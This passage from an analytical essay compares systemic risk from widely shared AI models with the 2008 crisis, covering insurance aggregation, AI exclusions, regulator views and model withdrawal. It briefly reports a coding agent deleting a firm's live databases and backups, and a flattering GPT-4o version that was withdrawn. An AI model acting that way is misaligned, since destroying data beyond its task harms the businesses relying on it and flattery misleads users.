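Other investors had bought guarantees, many of them from the same few firms. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on nearly $80 billion of CDOs. Its contracts let buyers demand cash as security when the CDOs lost value or AIG's credit rating fell, even if no bond had defaulted. Both happened, and AIG ran short of cash. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered it a loan of up to $85 billion, partly because many banks would have lost their guarantees at once if AIG had failed.

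The fall in house prices set off defaults, and the resulting foreclosures helped drive prices down further. Lenders usually sold repossessed houses quickly and cheaply, which lowered the value of nearby houses and pushed more owners into negative equity.

### Which of these links AI deployments have

Most AI work has no counterpart to a forced sale. When a model misreads an invoice, the firm may pay the wrong amount, but nobody has to sell anything, and the mistake doesn't make the next invoice harder to read. For work like this, g is close to zero, and 10,000 mistakes cost about 10,000 times as much as one, as long as people can still find and correct them.

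When many mistakes arrive together, a firm may not have enough staff to correct them all. Suppose its staff can correct 100 mistakes a day at $50 each, and each uncorrected mistake costs $5,000. A day with 100 mistakes costs $5,000. On a day with 900, staff correct 100 and miss the other 800, which brings the cost to about $4 million. The number of mistakes has risen ninefold and the cost about 800-fold, even though the firm has borrowed nothing. Spare staff time protects the firm as equity protected homeowners, and both can run out suddenly.

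Mistakes can also pass from one firm to another. An ordering agent that reads a stock figure that is too low buys too much, and the supplier's agent may treat the order as a sign of rising demand. The error spreads further if nobody along the way checks the physical stock.

Finance already has all the links from 2008, and AI could strengthen some of them. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that institutions with the same model will see the same risk and sell at the same moment, leaving nobody to buy. He compares this with August 2007, when funds that followed the same trading strategies sold their positions at the same time. He adds that bank treasuries, which manage a bank's cash, are among the largest users of AI in banking. An AI that holds its position or buys in a mild shock would calm the market, but it would have reason to sell before anyone else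 if the bank's survival seemed to be at risk. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while the slower Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to estimate the feedback. In their model, AI traders share part of their errors, and their predictions affect the values they are predicting. Without that second effect, the multiplier is exactly 1, so shared errors make prices swing more but don't set off further rounds of loss. With it, Meng and Chen put g between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The evidence for these numbers is indirect. They infer an AI adoption rate of about 70% from how similar investors' holdings had become, but holdings can become similar for other reasons, such as the popularity of index funds. The estimate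 also doesn't apply to AI used in hospitals or on invoices.

AI companies also borrow money to build data centres. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bank of England counted their "increasingly complex and opaque debt" among the threats to British finance. Danielsson thinks this debt would endanger the whole financial system mainly if banks held it. A fall in the value of AI companies is different from a failure of their models, but a model failure could cause such a fall. If a serious fault drove customers away from a heavily indebted developer, its lenders could lose money even if they had never used the model.

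### Ten thousand claims or one event

Insurers have to distinguish scattered failures from simultaneous ones because they must hold enough money to pay for either. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims have separate causes, they cost about $100 million a year and exceed $131 million in only about one year in 1,000. Now suppose the only possible cause of claims is a fault in a shared model, with a 1% chance each year of affecting every policyholder at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

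| | Separate causes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a typical year | about $100 million | $0 |
| Claims in a bad year | $131 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per policy | about $10,200 | about $83,000 |

The premium calculation assumes that the year's premiums and the insurer's capital must together cover claims in the bad year, that investors want an extra 8% a year on that capital, and that the insurer has no other costs. The total premium in millions of dollars is then (100 + 0.08 × bad-year claims)/1.08. Customers pay about eight times as much for the same average loss because the insurer has to keep almost $10 billion available for an event that may not happen for a century. Few customers would pay $83,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

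The claims record is misleading here too, because an insurer exposed only to the shared fault has a 90% chance of seeing no claims in its first ten years. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, who spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date" and of the need to understand how AI risks aggregate. Few claims so far would be encouraging evidence about scattered failures, but if AI cover had only just begun, they would be compatible with either column of the table.

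An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any one event. If 10,000 policyholders each lost $1 million in the same event and the limit was $500 million, each would receive $50,000. The insurer would survive, but the policyholders would bear the other $9.5 billion.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business liability policies didn't mention AI, so they probably covered it by default. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was a small part of a product. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

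In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms for much of the American market, introduced standard wording for AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms that exclude injury, property damage or advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI from different parts of a policy. In July an ISO executive who helped write the forms did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them.

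The broadest account is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. By July, ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. These figures don't measure how many insurers have stopped covering AI, since an insurer with permission to exclude it may still cover it because its customers want it.

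A broad exclusion could reflect an insurer's fear of scattered claims or of simultaneous ones. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Chubb's approach fits that worry most closely. According to Tom's Hardware, it agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could affect many customers at once. QBE instead capped its cover for fines under the EU's AI Act at 2.5% of the policy's total, or $125,000 on a $5 million policy. That kind of cap applies whether there is one claim or thousands.

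Insurers might have wanted exclusions even if every AI failure were independent, because they cannot see which models their customers use or how carefully those customers check the output. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States also rose about elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal said that most AI litigation had concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Insurers' conduct shows that people with money at stake take joint failure seriously, but it can't show how likely joint failure is.

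Cyber insurers have responded less uniformly. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading ones now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though sometimes with low limits, and that some exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers. Assured (2026), a broker with an interest in selling such policies, knew of no cyber claim refused because AI was involved, and reported that the insurer QBE had said it was not pulling back.

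The nearest counterpart to AIG's guarantees may be older insurance policies that don't mention AI. CSIS cites an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced. An insurer that had sold thousands of these policies to customers of one model would have unintentionally guaranteed that model thousands of times. Unlike AIG, insurers do not usually have to hand over cash when a customer's risk merely looks worse, so they would have more time to pay.

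Exclusions reduce that danger by leaving the losses with the firms that use AI. Those firms can recover little from the developer, though developers do cover customers for some copyright claims. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a firm that pays $50,000 a year and suffers a $1 million loss could recover at most $50,000. In 2008 too much of the risk ended up with a few guarantors, whereas here much of it would fall on many firms, including small ones that could not survive a large loss. CSIS recommends that the federal government cover catastrophic joint losses above what the industry can bear, much as it already does for terrorism.

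### What financial authorities expect

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In December 2025 its advisory committee published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025). In *AI and Systemic Risk*, a column about the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and two co-authors warn that widespread use of similar models can lead to correlated exposures and amplify market reactions, and that a small number of providers can become single points of failure. They also expect that good early performance will lead people to trust AI too much, and that AI that relies on past data will have difficulty with events absent from that data.

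Their proposals include revised capital requirements, stronger circuit breakers (rules that halt trading when prices move too fast) and making AI providers bear an appropriate share of the risk. Capital requirements and circuit breakers would lower g, so that a joint failure did less damage, but they would not make models fail independently. Lowering g is probably easier for a financial regulator, who can make a bank borrow less but has little influence over how a developer trains a model.

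The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raises a similar concern in *Financial Stability in Focus*, giving the example of common weaknesses in widely used models that cause many firms to misestimate certain risks. Members of the Bank's AI consortium noted that outside suppliers often change their systems at short notice and that firms have limited control over this, which the members saw as a potential source of correlated risk (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Meng and Chen also list the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, among the bodies that have identified AI-driven convergence as an emerging concern.

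British authorities have powers over suppliers that the financial system depends on, but had not used them by April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complaining that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". A minister replied that the government expected to name the first suppliers that year.

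Danielsson doubts that a technical failure alone would cause a crisis. He calls the dangerous case a double coincidence, in which the failure occurs while the financial system is already under stress. Suppose a fault delays a bank's payments for six hours. On a quiet day, the other banks would assume its computers had broken down, and would wait. On 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman's collapse, they might have assumed the bank had run out of money. They would then have held back their own payments to it and perhaps to others. Officials who could have reassured them would have been busy with earlier emergencies.

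His argument helps to explain why so many outages have caused no lasting damage, and it implies that they are poor evidence about the next one. Surviving fifty failures on quiet days doesn't show that a system would survive one in a crisis. If bad failures occurred on 1% of days and severe stress on 2%, and the two were unrelated, they would fall on the same day about once in 14 years. But Danielsson notes that an attacker can wait for stress, or create it with a false report that a bank is failing. Stress might also cause the technical failure, if markets behaved in ways that the models weren't trained on. The argument is about finance, where doubt alone can ruin a bank, whereas a wrong dose in a hospital harms the patient whether or not there is a crisis.

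### Withdrawing a model

Perhaps the largest difference from 2008 is that somebody can switch a model off, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But this only helps if it happens before the damage is done. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of the software firm PocketOS. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest surviving copy was three months old.

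Withdrawing a faulty model also costs much less if the developer has a sound version to restore. Suppose a model handles a million tasks a day, and a faulty update causes 10,000 extra errors a day at $200 each, or $2 million a day. If the developer restores the previous version, the errors stop and customers hardly notice. If it has to switch the model off, and each undone task costs $5, customers lose $5 million a day, more than the fault was costing them. The developer could then reasonably leave the faulty model running while it worked on a repair. A misaligned disposition could put a developer in this position, since earlier versions may have it too, and the harm it might do is much harder to estimate than the cost of a misread invoice.

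Withdrawing a model can also disrupt products that were working well. In June 2026, Amazon's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the US export control directive, a reason unrelated to the tasks the models performed. The power to withdraw a model is therefore itself a common factor. A firm that had tested its product on only one model would have had to run an untested replacement or stop work.

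If many banks used the same model to manage their cash, withdrawing the model during a crisis could be the technical failure in Danielsson's double coincidence. Leaving it in service could be just as dangerous if its output was wrong in the same way for all of them. A bank that had kept staff able to do the work by hand could switch to them instead, but it would have to pay them even in years when they weren't needed.

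Withdrawing a model does not repair the work it has already finished. Suppose a model writes 1,000 small programs a day, and one in 200 contains the same security hole. If the developer discovers this after 200 days and withdraws the model, no new holes appear, but 1,000 of the 200,000 existing programs still have one. If each hole has a 5% chance a year of causing a loss and nobody repairs any, about 50 will cause losses in the first year and about 400 within ten years. Those losses would be scattered, and firms could deal with them one by one. But because the holes are identical, an attacker who learned of them could use the same method on all 1,000 programs in a week.

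To prevent that, the owners would first have to find out which programs the model had written, then inspect 200 of them for every hole they found. They would also have to work quickly. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its first use by attackers had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to roughly 10 hours in 2026. If the developer explained why it had withdrawn the model, it could set off the attacks before most owners had made repairs, but without an explanation the owners would not know that they had anything to repair.

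Lenders stopped making the riskiest loans in 2007, but existing loans, including those to homeowners who had bought at the top of the market, kept defaulting for years. Firms that sell software or other finished work may no longer be insured against this kind of delayed harm. One of the three ISO forms excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI from the part of a liability policy that covers products already sold and jobs already completed.
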